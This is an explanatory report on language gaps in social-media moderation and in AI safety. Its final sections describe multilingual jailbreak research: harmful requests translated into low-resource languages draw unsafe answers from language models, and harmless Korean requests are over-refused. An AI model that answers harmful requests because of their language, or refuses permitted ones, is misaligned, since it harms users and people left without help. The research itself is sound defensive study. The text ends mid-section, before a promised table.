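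X says it identified the most common languages in the reports its moderators reviewed, and hired people who speak them. This method can keep the gaps in place, as in Facebook's lowest tier of countries, because a language that no moderator reads will seem to need little moderation.

INACH, a network of groups that work against online hate, compiled counts of Meta's reviewers for Facebook and Instagram from the company's DSA reports. The counts include 212 reviewers for English, 154 for Dutch (X has none), 63 for Czech, 56 for Croatian, 55 for Bulgarian, 39 for Danish and 6 for Estonian. Relative to national populations, that is about 4 reviewers per million people in Estonia, 6 or 7 in Czechia and Denmark, 9 in Bulgaria and 14 in Croatia. Small EU languages therefore do not systematically have fewer reviewers per person at Meta.

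Since July 2025 all platforms have had to use the same template, and the first reports in that format came out in February 2026. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) shows that the numbers from the eight largest social media platforms are still hard to compare. X listed slightly more moderators proficient in English than it had moderators in total. TikTok used country codes in place of seven language codes in its staffing file, so Irish, for example, appeared as Ireland. Facebook and Instagram share their moderators, so adding their counts would count the same people twice.

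The new reports should also show how well each platform's software works in each official EU language. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages. LinkedIn covered 22 and X covered 7. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube broke the figures down by country instead, and Pinterest provided no breakdown. Overall, X reported that its software catches 98.7 percent of violations, while Facebook reported 52 percent and YouTube reported 0.15 percent for users' videos and comments. The companies are probably measuring different things, and none of them can count violations that nobody found.

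The Danish government's Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati reviewed the same eight platforms in *Ugennemsigtige rapporter peger på huller i techgiganters indholdsmoderation* (2026) and concluded that they still give the EU's languages unequal priority.

### What happened to hateful tweets in eight languages

The number of moderators measures a platform's effort, but one with good software might need few moderators to protect people. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) revisits the same day of tweets to see what happened to the harmful ones. The tweets had been collected about ten minutes after posting, before Twitter had much time to remove any.

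The researchers sampled tweets in Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish, and from English-language users in the US, India, Nigeria and Kenya. Each of the twelve groups contributed 30,000 tweets picked at random and 15,000 picked in proportion to their early likes, replies and shares, for a total of 540,000. Three native speakers labelled every tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, following Twitter's policy at the time. Tweets counted as hateful only if they attacked a protected group, not if they were merely abusive. The labellers agreed only moderately, which shows that the line between hateful and merely abusive tweets is blurred.

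By February 2023, five months after the tweets appeared, 144 of the 706 hateful tweets in the random language samples, or 20.4 percent, were no longer online. That is the most Twitter could have removed, because the data do not distinguish tweets that Twitter deleted from tweets that their writers deleted. Account suspensions, which only Twitter can impose, explain 8.6 of the 20.4 percentage points.

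Hateful tweets were 2.6 percentage points more likely to disappear than other tweets, but the margin of error includes zero. Twitter acted far more often on other violations, with 56 percent of scam tweets and 50 percent of adult tweets gone. It was no more likely to remove hateful tweets that called for violence or had the most early engagement than other hateful tweets.

| Language | Hateful tweets among 30,000 | Gone after five months |
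|---|---|---|
| English | 58 | 26% |
| Indonesian | 37 | 24% |
| Turkish | 151 | 23% |
| Arabic | 76 | 22% |
| French | 181 | 20% |
| Spanish | 97 | 18% |
| German | 74 | 16% |
| Portuguese | 32 | 9% |

English comes first and Portuguese last, but the Portuguese figure rests on three removed tweets. The researchers tested whether the extra chance of removal for hateful tweets varied with language and found no significant difference. But the sample had so few hateful tweets that the test could reliably detect only gaps of about 18 to 26 points or more, so a twofold difference in removal between two languages could have gone undetected. A version that also controlled for scams and adult content, run on a third of the data, found significant variation overall, though no single language stood out clearly. The results don't establish that Twitter treated hateful tweets equally across languages.

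The same caution applies to the country samples, the part of the audit most relevant to whether smaller markets get less protection. Among hateful tweets in English, 19 percent of those from India had disappeared, compared with 15 percent from the US, 10 percent from Kenya and 8 percent from Nigeria. These figures are weak evidence that African users get less protection than American ones, because the samples are small: 4 of 51 tweets had disappeared in the Nigerian sample and 8 of 52 in the American one. The researchers could also identify the country of only about a quarter of users.

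German is the more surprising case because hateful German tweets were no more likely to disappear than others, even though platforms faced fines of up to 50 million euros under NetzDG for systematically failing to remove illegal posts. Tonneau and colleagues suggest that this was because the German authorities had in practice fined companies for poor reporting and procedures, not for leaving posts up.

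Elon Musk bought Twitter about a month after the tweets appeared, which makes it harder to tell who was responsible. The old moderation team was still in place for the first weeks, when most removals probably happen, and excluding the accounts that Twitter reinstated under Musk did not change the results.

The staffing comparison assumed that a million posts need the same number of moderators in any language, but the audit found 97 hateful tweets per 30,000 in Spanish, 58 in English and 32 in Portuguese. Per hateful tweet, Spanish has about 4 percent as many moderators as English, compared with 7 percent when all tweets are counted. Arabic has about 5 percent, and Portuguese rises from 9 percent to about 16. These percentages are rough because the counts are small, but the gap with English remains large in all three languages.

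### Who the reported staff could have protected

The second half of the audit simulates what Twitter's moderators could have achieved. A classifier scores every tweet for hate, the system multiplies the score by a measure of early engagement, and people review the tweets with the highest results. Tonneau and colleagues took the number of moderators from X's autumn 2023 report and assumed that 31 percent of them worked on hate speech, the share of X's manual decisions that concerned hate in 2024. Each moderator reviews 100 tweets an hour for eight hours, and three moderators check each reviewed tweet.

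German had 81 moderators, so about 25 would work on hate. They could check 25 × 100 × 8 ÷ 3, or about 6,700 tweets a day. By the audit's figures, users posted about 1.3 million original German tweets that day, so the team could check about one in 190. Spanish had 20 moderators, so about six would work on hate. They could check about 1,650 of roughly 12 million tweets, or fewer than one in 7,000.

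Across the six languages with reported staff, this prevented an average of 24.5 percent of exposure to hateful tweets. The reductions were meaningful in English, French and German and close to zero in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. The average excludes Indonesian and Turkish because X had reported no moderators for them.

Poor software is only part of the reason. The researchers scored each classifier by its average precision, which is 1 if it ranks every hateful tweet above every other tweet and about 0.003 if it ranks them at random. The best Arabic classifier scored 0.08, so moderators would waste most of their time on harmless posts. But the best Spanish and Portuguese classifiers scored 0.28 and 0.21, both better than English at 0.11. Spanish and Portuguese readers went unprotected in the simulation mainly because there were hardly any moderators to read the flagged posts.

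This is compatible with the audit's other result, that removal did not differ detectably by language, because that result measures what Twitter did and this one measures what its staff could have done. Having 81 German-speaking moderators does not help German readers if those moderators spend their time on other things, or if hateful tweets never reach the top of their lists. In the simulation, German moderators see about 25 percent of all hateful German tweets. Of the 74 in the audit, 16 percent disappeared, including those that their writers deleted. With so few tweets the difference could be chance, but it fits the rest of the audit, in which Twitter hardly prioritised hate in any language.

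Some of the removals also depended little on anyone reading the language. Many of the accounts Twitter suspended were spam accounts, which software can often recognise by their age and behaviour. In the Arabic sample, Twitter had suspended 27 percent of the accounts that had not posted hate but only 12 percent of those that had. If spam sweeps and users' own deletions account for most of the removals, removal rates can be similar across languages even when the numbers of moderators differ.

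The simulation is also generous in ranking tweets partly by their engagement in the first ten minutes and then measuring success by how much of that same engagement it would have prevented. A real system would have to predict what people will see later, and would do worse. Other assumptions have the opposite effect. The 2023 staff numbers probably understate Twitter's capacity in September 2022, before the job cuts, and three reviewers per tweet is more than platforms normally use.

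The staffing figures are therefore good evidence of unequal capacity, but the evidence of unequal results for hate speech in 2022 is weak because protection was poor almost everywhere. Neither study shows whether abuse moves to less protected languages, since neither followed posters over time. Someone who wants to insult a minority in Brazil also gains little from switching to a language with fewer moderators that Brazilians do not read. Studies of individual languages, such as Tamil and Kiswahili, show more clearly how these gaps affect speakers and moderators.

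### What more moderators would cost

Tonneau and colleagues also estimated the cost of preventing 80 percent of exposure to hateful tweets. For each language, they multiplied the number of moderators needed by an hourly wage and by 2,920 hours, which is eight hours a day all year. They set the wage at 20 dollars for English and, for the other languages, adjusted it to local prices in the most populous country where people mainly speak the language. The adjusted wage was 15.15 dollars for German, 10.94 for Spanish (based on Mexico) and 4.53 for Arabic (based on Egypt).

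Twitter would have needed 21,665 moderator positions to cover all eight languages, at a cost of about 400 million dollars a year, or 7.9 percent of its 2021 revenue of 5.08 billion dollars. English alone would cost 1.3 percent of revenue, and German about 21 million dollars, with a margin of error from 8 to 30 million. At the wages used for these estimates, that is about 1,100 positions for English and 470 for German. According to the simulation, X already had roughly 640 English-speaking and 25 German-speaking moderators working on hate, so it needed less than twice its existing staff for English but nearly 19 times its existing staff for German.

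The cost estimate depends most on how carefully people are assumed to review tweets. With one reviewer per tweet instead of three, and 200 tweets an hour instead of 100, the total falls from 7.9 to 1.3 percent of revenue and the German cost falls to 3.4 million dollars. Preventing most exposure to hateful tweets is much cheaper than finding most of them, because two-thirds got no engagement in their first ten minutes and the top 11 percent got 80 percent of the engagement. Showing 80 percent of all hateful tweets to moderators would cost 16.6 percent of revenue.

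These figures cover wages only, not managers, training or software. X also earns far less now than Twitter did in 2021. It took in 710 million dollars from advertising in the first half of 2026, according to Social Media Today. At that rate, 400 million dollars would be about 28 percent of a year's advertising revenue. However, there could be less work now, since X may carry fewer posts than in 2022 and better AI models could rank them more accurately.

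Tonneau and colleagues compare the costs with the largest fines that regulators can impose. These are 10 percent of worldwide turnover under the UK's Online Safety Act, 6 percent under the DSA and 50 million euros under NetzDG. Moderating hate in English and German would cost far less than the maximum fine, so they argue that the penalties are already high enough to make moderation the rational choice if regulators enforce them. But a company weighs the cost against the fine it expects, and regulators have rarely come close to the maximum. The Commission's first DSA fine, 120 million euros against X in December 2025, was for breaking transparency rules, not for leaving up hateful posts.

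The comparison is also least helpful for the languages that need the most moderators. English, French and German account for only about 2,000 of the 21,665 positions. Arabic and Turkish, for which the classifiers work worst, make up much of the total, but Tonneau and colleagues treat them as outside the reach of the EU and UK laws. A platform that hired exactly as many moderators as those fines justify would add people in English, French and German, and could add none in Arabic or Turkish.

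## Moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua

The EU's reporting rules cover EU languages, so platforms do not have to publish how many people moderate Tamil or Kiswahili. Most of what outsiders know about moderation in such languages comes from users and from moderators willing to talk. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a non-profit organisation in Washington, studied four low-resource languages, which have little digital text for training AI systems, however many people speak them. Its researchers covered each language in *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024), *Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024), *Moderating Tamil Content on Social Media* (Bhatia and Elswah, 2025) and *Moderating Quechua Content on Social Media* (Thakur, 2025). *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025)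 then compared the four.

Over 18 months they interviewed 69 people, including moderators, company policy staff and digital rights advocates, and held roundtables with 39 language-technology experts. They also surveyed 562 frequent social media users in ten countries:

| Language | Speakers | Respondents | Had posts removed or restricted | Worried about removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil (India, Sri Lanka) | 80 million | 147 | 58% | 78% |
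| Quechua (Peru, Ecuador, Bolivia) | 10 million | 161 | 42% | 69% |
| Maghrebi Arabic (Morocco, Algeria, Tunisia) | 100 million | 111 | 41% | 62% |
| Kiswahili (Kenya, Tanzania) | 80 million | 143 | 22% | 50% |

The survey had no English-speaking comparison group, so it cannot show that these users lose more posts than Americans do. Local partners, including digital rights groups, distributed the survey, so it probably attracted people who already cared about removals. Some of the removals were presumably correct, and some Quechua respondents post only in Spanish. The low Kiswahili figure could mean that platforms moderate Kiswahili accurately or that they barely moderate it. The interviews are better evidence because they explain how the errors happen.

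### From upload to decision

Moderation software has to identify a comment's language before it can pick a classifier. A young Tunisian's comment may be in Arabizi, which is Arabic written in Latin letters and numerals, and may switch to French halfway through. A system that misidentifies it as French will score it with the wrong classifier. Tamil speakers also often write in Latin letters, and Quechua speakers spell the same word in different ways. In Nairobi, young people use Sheng, a mix of Kiswahili, English and other languages that changes with popular music. Character encoding can also cause problems. Facebook's software struggled with Burmese, which moved to Unicode, the standard encoding for text, only in 2019.

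The system may then translate the comment. Leung's *Digital Multilingualism and Platform Governance* describes a Burmese post that told readers to kill every "kalar" (a slur for Muslims) in Myanmar. Facebook's software translated it as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar," which an English-speaking reviewer would have had no reason to remove. Some companies still use translation in moderation. A representative of one company told CDT that the company sometimes machine-translated Quechua posts into Spanish for review. Tamil moderators had to judge posts that software had translated into English, without knowing which language they were written in.

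The alternative is a multilingual classifier, which applies patterns learned mostly from English to languages with less data. That data can be unrepresentative, since text in small languages often comes from religious works and Wikipedia. Much of the Tamil text comes from government documents and classical literature, which differ a lot from how people write online. Elswah found that labelling firms often give text in any Arabic dialect to annotators from any Arab country. Even harmless words can confuse these annotators, such as *qar'a*, which means a bottle of water in Algeria and a pumpkin in Tunisia.

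If the classifier is confident enough that the comment breaks a rule, the system can remove it or show it to fewer people. If the classifier is unsure, a person reviews the comment. If it gives the comment a low score, nobody reviews it unless a user complains. TikTok moderators said that only people review posts from accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers. The classifier's mistakes therefore mainly affect ordinary users.

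User reports can bring a missed post to a reviewer, but only 46 percent of the Kiswahili speakers who had reported something said the platform acted on it. In the Maghreb, about half of those who had reported something were dissatisfied with the response.

Reviewers usually work for contractors in regional hubs. In Nairobi, contractors for Meta and TikTok hired almost only Kenyans to review Kiswahili content from all of East Africa. A former moderator told Elswah that when a Tanzanian post was unclear, the reviewer would ask the quality analyst, who was also Kenyan. Moderators also had little time to work out what unclear posts meant. They reported handling 700 to 1,000 items a day, and at 1,000 items, an eight-hour shift with a one-hour break leaves about 25 seconds for each.

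### Missed harm and wrongful removal

A Tanzanian content creator reported a Facebook account that was impersonating one of her relatives, and a month later it was still there. She then emailed someone she knew at Meta, and the account was gone in less than two hours. She blamed the delay on the account being in Swahili. One case does not prove that, since English speakers sometimes wait too, but the quick removal suggests that the decision was easy once somebody competent looked at it.

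Instagram made the opposite error. Creators in the Maghreb noticed that it instantly hid any comment containing "Allah Akbar" ("God is the greatest"). People use the phrase in prayer and to express joy, but it also appears in terrorist videos. A researcher at a social media company suggested that nobody involved in training the model had been able to point this out.

A reviewer who doesn't know local usage can both remove harmless posts and miss abuse. *Shoga* usually means "friend" in Tanzania and "gay" in Kenya, so a Kenyan reviewer could mistake a Tanzanian's greeting for an insult, and a Tanzanian reviewer could miss abuse of a gay Kenyan. One person CDT interviewed experienced both errors. The platform left up harassing messages despite repeated reports, then removed the screenshots this person posted of them.

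Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that missed harm and wrongful removal usually both happen because software judges posts by their words and not by what the writer is doing with them. More data would not necessarily fix this. They cite research in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive, although English has more training data than any other language. Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) also treat the problem as systemic in *Think Outside the Data*, for which they interviewed 22 AI experts who work on the four CDT languages.

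### Why stricter enforcement can make things worse

A platform accused of neglecting a language can lower the score at which its software acts on a post, but whether this helps depends on how well the software can tell harmful posts from harmless ones. In the audit of Twitter from September 2022, about 250 in every 100,000 Arabic tweets were hateful. Suppose a platform wants to catch 200 of those 250. A good classifier might also flag 1 percent of the harmless tweets, or about 1,000. A poor one that can barely tell them apart might have to flag 70 percent, or about 70,000. If the software removes whatever it flags, the poor classifier would remove most harmless tweets. If people check the flagged tweets at 25 seconds each, the good classifier creates just over one shift of work and the poor one about 70.

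Sabadin and colleagues found the same trade-off with a keyword list. They tested it on harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as replies that quote an insult to condemn it, and on hateful sentences without slurs. The English list flagged 53 percent of the harmless sentences and missed 61 percent of the hateful ones. Adding back the very common words they had left out reduced the misses to 46 percent but raised the share of harmless sentences flagged to 70 percent. In Arabic the list flagged 4 percent of the harmless sentences and missed all the hateful ones. It flagged nothing in Hindi written in Latin letters, because its Hindi entries are in Devanagari, the usual Hindi script. A comparison based only on wrongful removals would therefore suggest that the list treated Hindi speakers best.

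Careless enforcement can also damage future classifiers, because they are trained on reviewers' decisions. If a Kenyan reviewer misreads a Tanzanian joke, the next classifier may make the same mistake. Users who expect their posts to be wrongly removed start to write differently. Some in the Maghreb drop the dots from Arabic letters, add spaces or replace letters with numbers, and Tamil speakers put asterisks in words. Companies retrain their models on these spellings, and users invent new ones. Some users organise groups to report an account until the platform removes it, which can stop a harasser but can also silence a critic.

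Some Quechua speakers told CDT that posting in Quechua let them say things that platforms would probably remove in Spanish. This is the closest the CDT studies come to showing displacement, because people who expected enforcement in one language moved to another where there was less of it. The evidence comes from only a few interviews, though, and the speakers saw the practice as a way around unfair rules, not as misuse. Posting in Quechua would also be of little use to a scammer who wanted to reach Spanish speakers.

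### One rulebook or several

Meta, X and YouTube apply mostly the same rules everywhere, so on paper a Tunisian has the same protection as a German. Company staff told Elswah and colleagues that this is the practical way to handle billions of posts, that it treats two people posting about the same event equally, and that it gives governments less room to demand exceptions. Moderators also found a single rulebook easier to learn. A former policy employee said it was simpler to apply the strictest version required by a major market such as Europe everywhere than to write a separate one for Europe.

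A gap in a platform's global rules affects every country where they apply. Tamil users said that platforms left up caste-based harassment because the rules, written in the US, did not list caste as a protected characteristic. Quechua moderators worked from rules translated from English to Spanish and then to Quechua, and harmful words with no Spanish equivalent stayed up because no rule clearly covered them. In *Content Moderation Futures*, Blackwell (2025) ran workshops with 33 moderation professionals and similarly concluded that attempts to write universal rules produce vague, Western-centric ones.

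TikTok adapts some of its rules to each region. It allowed videos of khat, a leaf chewed as a stimulant, from Kenya but not from Tanzania. It removed videos from Gulf countries that showed women in short sleeves but allowed the same clothes in Tunisia. Interviewees thought TikTok did this to attract users in poorer countries. Moderators kept forgetting which rule applied where. Local rules can also suppress people who challenge local norms, for instance on women's rights.

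TikTok has local rules, but its Kiswahili moderators were mostly Kenyan too, so local rules do not guarantee local reviewers. Elswah and colleagues say contractors hired this way mainly to avoid dealing with visas. That explanation is not very convincing for Kenya, since an advocate there told Elswah that companies chose the country partly because it is easy to bring in workers from elsewhere in Africa. A former moderator's simpler explanation was that the companies assumed "Swahili is just Swahili".

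JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform with about three million daily users, assigns posts from each country to moderators from that country and relies much more on people than on software. Digital rights activists praise the results, but Elswah doubts that much larger platforms could copy this approach. They may not need to copy all of it, since adding a few Tanzanians to the Nairobi teams would address the most obvious gap.

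Companies also told CDT that moderation software for these languages is difficult and expensive to build because there is so little data. Data is indeed scarce, but researchers in these regions have built datasets with help from students and friends, and CDT found that few companies use them. Enforcement also depends on companies' priorities. A policy lead at one US company described a "coverage model" in which the team considered tailoring enforcement to Tamil only during a crisis or under government pressure. Meta's approach to scam ads in Japan was similarly a response to regulators.

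### Whether language models have narrowed the gap

Large language models might help, because they can interpret a sentence without a list of forbidden words and many handle dozens of languages. Sabadin and colleagues tested three "guard models", language models trained to judge whether text is harmful. They measured how often each one rated a hateful sentence without slurs as more harmful than a harmless sentence that resembles hate. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect system scores 1. The last column shows individual native speakers' accuracy on the same sentences, averaged over the hateful and the harmless ones.

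| Language | Keyword list | Qwen3Guard (small) | Qwen3Guard (larger) | PolyGuard | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Polish | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Arabic | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The larger models did much better than the small one in nine of the eleven languages tested, including Polish, but barely better in Arabic and no better in Hindi written in Latin letters. The gap between the best and worst languages therefore grew from 0.20 for the small model to 0.33 for PolyGuard. In Arabic, PolyGuard flagged 69 percent of the harmless sentences, more than in any other language, and missed 16 percent of the hateful ones, compared with less than 6 percent in the nine better-served languages.

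Native speakers judge the sentences well, so the sentences themselves are not the obstacle. An older toxicity classifier also scored 0.64 on the Hindi sentences, better than all three guard models, though it wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless ones. The gap probably depends on each model's training data, and developers could narrow it.

All three researchers work for or advise a company that sells software for detecting harmful behaviour, so they have an interest in showing that existing methods fail. The models they tested are also small and designed to check requests to chatbots, not social media posts. The far larger models that AI companies sold in late 2026 may do better, but running them on every post would cost much more. But the tests probably understate the problem for the CDT languages, because they did not include Kiswahili, Tamil or Quechua.

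Companies have begun using language models for Quechua, which surprised many of the linguists and developers CDT interviewed, who thought the technology was not ready. Thakur (2026) examined comments about Quechua women influencers on TikTok and YouTube during 2025 and found that people abused the women for their race, gender and language. Thakur blames ineffective reporting and moderation rules as well as AI tools that work worse in Quechua, so a better model would solve only part of the problem.

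## Whether AI models refuse harmful requests equally across languages

Late in training, developers teach language models to refuse harmful requests, using examples that are mostly in English. They rely on the models to refuse such requests in languages like Bengali too, although the training may have included no refusals in those languages. Researchers test this by measuring the unsafe rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2023 tests, OpenAI's GPT-4 had an unsafe rate of 79 percent in low-resource languages and less than 15 percent in high-resource ones.

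### Why refusals learned in English may not carry over

Lemofouet and colleagues reviewed 50 studies and found several reasons for the gap in refusals between languages. Models see little text in many languages, and few native speakers have rated answers in those languages for training. The common explanation was that a model that understands a language poorly does not recognise harmful requests in it.

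Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested that explanation on three small open-weight models in 23 languages. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. Ten languages with more than 1 percent counted as high-resource, and six with less than 0.1 percent counted as low-resource: Kiswahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. The table gives the share of harmful requests each model refused.

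| Model | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B (Google) | 94.5% | 70.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Meta) | 83.5% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba) | 85.6% | 28.8% |
| Average | 87.9% | 43.9% |

The average was 78.9 percent in the seven languages between these groups, including Arabic, Hindi and Korean. The models refused only 9.8 percent of harmless requests in low-resource languages, so they had not simply stopped working in those languages.

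To find out whether the models recognised the harm, the researchers looked at the numbers inside them. At each layer, a model turns a request x into a long list of numbers, h(x). The researchers averaged these lists over harmful requests in the ten high-resource languages, did the same for harmless requests, and took the difference:

v = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

The score s(x) = h(x) · v measures how much a new request resembles the harmful ones. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. This held even in some languages where the models answered most harmful requests, so the models could often tell harmful requests from harmless ones and still fail to refuse them.

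The model seems to refuse fewer harmful requests in low-resource languages because those requests get lower internal scores overall, so fewer reach the level that triggers a refusal. The invented scam ad in Khmer fell short of a fixed threshold in the same way. When the researchers raised the score, many of the missing refusals came back, which suggests that low scores helped cause the failures. Some requests still got through, so the paper's title is a little too strong, and the model's poor understanding of these languages probably explains part of the gap.

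A low refusal score is easier to correct than poor understanding. Aziz and colleagues built a switch that raises the score for requests it classifies as harmful and lowers it for the others, and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language. With the switch, the difference between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests rose from about 34 percentage points to 54.5. The models probably still performed much worse than they do in high-resource languages.

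### Thirteen models on the MultiJail test

Those three models are small and date from 2024. For newer and larger ones, the best evidence is a repeat of MultiJail, a test that Yue Deng and colleagues introduced in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023). MultiJail has 315 harmful requests in English, with human translations into nine other languages. Lee, Maurya and colleagues ran it on 13 models in *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026). The researchers came from Scale AI, a US company that supplies AI training data and tests, and the Korea AI Safety Institute, a government-backed body.

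They collected 81,900 responses, or two for each combination of request, language and model. Models gave unsafe answers 24.5 percent of the time in the low-resource languages (Bengali, Kiswahili and Javanese) and 22.2 percent of the time in the high-resource ones (English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese). Arabic, Korean and Thai formed a middle group. The gap in the table is the low-resource rate minus the high-resource rate, so a positive number means the model was less safe in low-resource languages.

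| Model | Access | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | Open-weight | −1.5 |
| Kimi K2 | Open-weight | −1.5 |
| Llama 4 | Open-weight | −1.1 |
| o4-mini | Closed | −0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | −0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | Closed | −0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Open-weight | −0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | +0.04 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Open-weight, small | +0.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | +2.8 |
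| Mistral Large 3 | Open-weight | +8.8 |
| EXAONE 3.5-7.8B | Open-weight, small | +9.4 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Open-weight, small | +17.4 |

Lee and colleagues write that all the frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had gaps within one point, but they list a gap of 2.8 points for Gemini 3 Pro. The Google model with a gap within one point is Gemma-2-9B, which is a small model. They also say all 13 models were released in 2025 and 2026, but Gemma-2-9B, EXAONE 3.5 and Llama 3.1-8B came out in 2024.

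Mistral Large 3, EXAONE 3.5 and Llama 3.1-8B account for the whole average gap. The other ten models average about −0.2 points. This matters more than the reported significance test, which gave p = 0.24 for the overall difference of 2.3 points. That p-value is puzzling, because a difference of that size over some 57,000 independent responses would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The responses are not independent, since the same requests recur in every language and model, but Lee and colleagues do not explain how they calculated the p-value. They also mark only the gaps for Mistral Large 3 and Qwen 3 as significant, although the larger gaps for EXAONE and Llama 3.1-8B should qualify if those models answered as many requests.

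A model can have a gap near zero and still be unsafe. The average unsafe rate was above 20 percent even in the high-resource languages, and a model that answered a third of harmful requests in every language would have no gap. In the safest models, a small gap in percentage points can also be a large relative difference. If a model's unsafe rate were 0.5 percent in English and 1 percent in Javanese, the gap would be half a point, but the risk would be twice as high in Javanese.

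A smaller experiment from September 2026 supports the result for Llama 3.1-8B. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* reports that the model gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful requests in English, but gave 35 unsafe answers to 375 requests (9.3 percent) in Hindi, Kiswahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The rates ranged from 6.7 percent in Tagalog to 10.7 percent in Kiswahili and Bengali. These rates are approximate because software translated the requests and a small guard model judged the answers. With only 75 English requests, the true English rate could also be as high as about 4 percent. The gap is probably real, though, since chance would rarely put all 35 unsafe answers outside English.

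### Less harmful answers in Korean

*ROK-FORTRESS* mainly compares English with Korean on requests about weapons, political violence, crime and sensitive military information. Of its 1,235 harmful requests, 670 mention particular places or institutions. Korean speakers prepared four versions of each of these, one for each combination of language (English or Korean) and setting (the US or South Korea), which separates the effect of the language from that of the country.

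Each request came with up to seven yes-or-no questions about what a harmful answer would contain, weighted from 1 to 3 by severity. A refusal scored zero. Otherwise the score was:

r = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of a question and yᵢ is 1 if the answer contained that harmful element. If the weights add up to 10, an answer containing one element of weight 3 and one of weight 1 scores 0.4. A model's result is its average score multiplied by 100.

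Lee and colleagues found that Korean requests produced less harm than English ones across 14 models, though they had expected more. Harm scores were on average ten points lower in Korean than in English, and about four points lower when the setting was Korean. On requests with no particular country, every model except Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen 3 scored lower in Korean. Mistral Large 3 had the largest drop, 28 points, although it had one of the largest gaps in the other direction on MultiJail.

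Part of the explanation is the test itself. Its writers had repeatedly refined the requests against models made by US companies, and translation probably removed some of what made the wording effective. To check this, the researchers reduced each request to one or two plain sentences. Models then complied with 9.6 percent of requests, and the average difference between English and Korean fell to 0.9 percentage points. But the closed models complied 4.5 points less often in Korean, while the five large open-weight models complied 6 points more often, as the older research would predict.

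The lower scores also came with more refusals of harmless requests (over-refusal). Each harmful request had a harmless counterpart on a similar subject, and this table shows how often models refused each kind.

| Version of the request | Closed models, harmful | Closed models, harmless | Open-weight models, harmful | Open-weight models, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, US or no setting | 61.2% | 7.0% | 23.2% | 4.6% |
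| Korean, US or no setting | 65.9% | 11.3% | 26.5% | 5.9% |
| English, Korean setting | 63.7% | 10.9% | 25.4% | 6.7% |
| Korean, Korean setting | 68.2% | 14.7% | 29.2% | 7.9% |

From the first row to the last, the closed models' refusals rose by 7.0 points for harmful requests and 7.7 points for harmless ones. The models became more cautious about Korean without getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. A Korean asking an innocent question about a Korean institution was about twice as likely to be refused as an American asking the equivalent question. The comparison between the first and last rows is not exact, because the last two rows include only requests tied to a country.

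Extra refusals don't fully explain the difference between Korean and English, since 12 of the 14 models also gave less harmful content in Korean when they did answer. This may be partly because the Korean answers were less detailed. They had about half as many characters as the English ones, although Korean conveys more per character, and they were longer when measured in tokens, the units in which models process text. The automated judges also agreed with human reviewers less often in Korean. In human labels on 97 of the tasks, the difference went in the same direction for all five models checked but was statistically significant for only two.

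Lee and colleagues cite two studies that found the opposite. CAGE, a 2026 project, found that requests adapted to Korean culture drew harmful answers more often than direct translations did. KSAFE-MM found the same for culturally specific requests, especially those with images. Both included harms specific to Korea, whereas *ROK-FORTRESS* mostly substituted Korean names into requests written by Americans. CAGE and KSAFE-MM are therefore better evidence about abuse that starts in Korea, while *ROK-FORTRESS* better isolates the effect of language. KSAFE-MM also found the same trade-off as Lee and colleagues. HyperCLOVA X, a model from the Korean company Naver, gave the fewest harmful answers to KSAFE-MM's culturally specific requests but refused most often.

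English has also compared badly with languages other than Korean. According to Lee and colleagues, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some frontier models gave more harmful answers in English than in lower-resource languages. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of this to weaker models being unable to give useful answers in those languages, which does not show that their safeguards work better there.

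### African languages and answers that only look like refusals

When a model answers a harmful question in broken Wolof, a refusal test may count the answer as safe even though the model did not refuse. *TukaBench* (2026), a test for African languages by Victor Akinode and colleagues, therefore sorts responses into harmful answers, real refusals, and responses in which the model failed to understand the request. If a model avoids harmful answers in a language only because it handles the language poorly, a more fluent version could be more dangerous to that language's speakers unless its refusals improve too.

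*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) found many such failures in ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Wolof and isiZulu. The test uses scenarios specific to the countries where people speak each language. An AI model generated the scenarios and requests, software translated them, and native speakers checked them. Another AI model then rated ten models' responses for safety and language quality. The table gives scores out of 100 for nine of the models.

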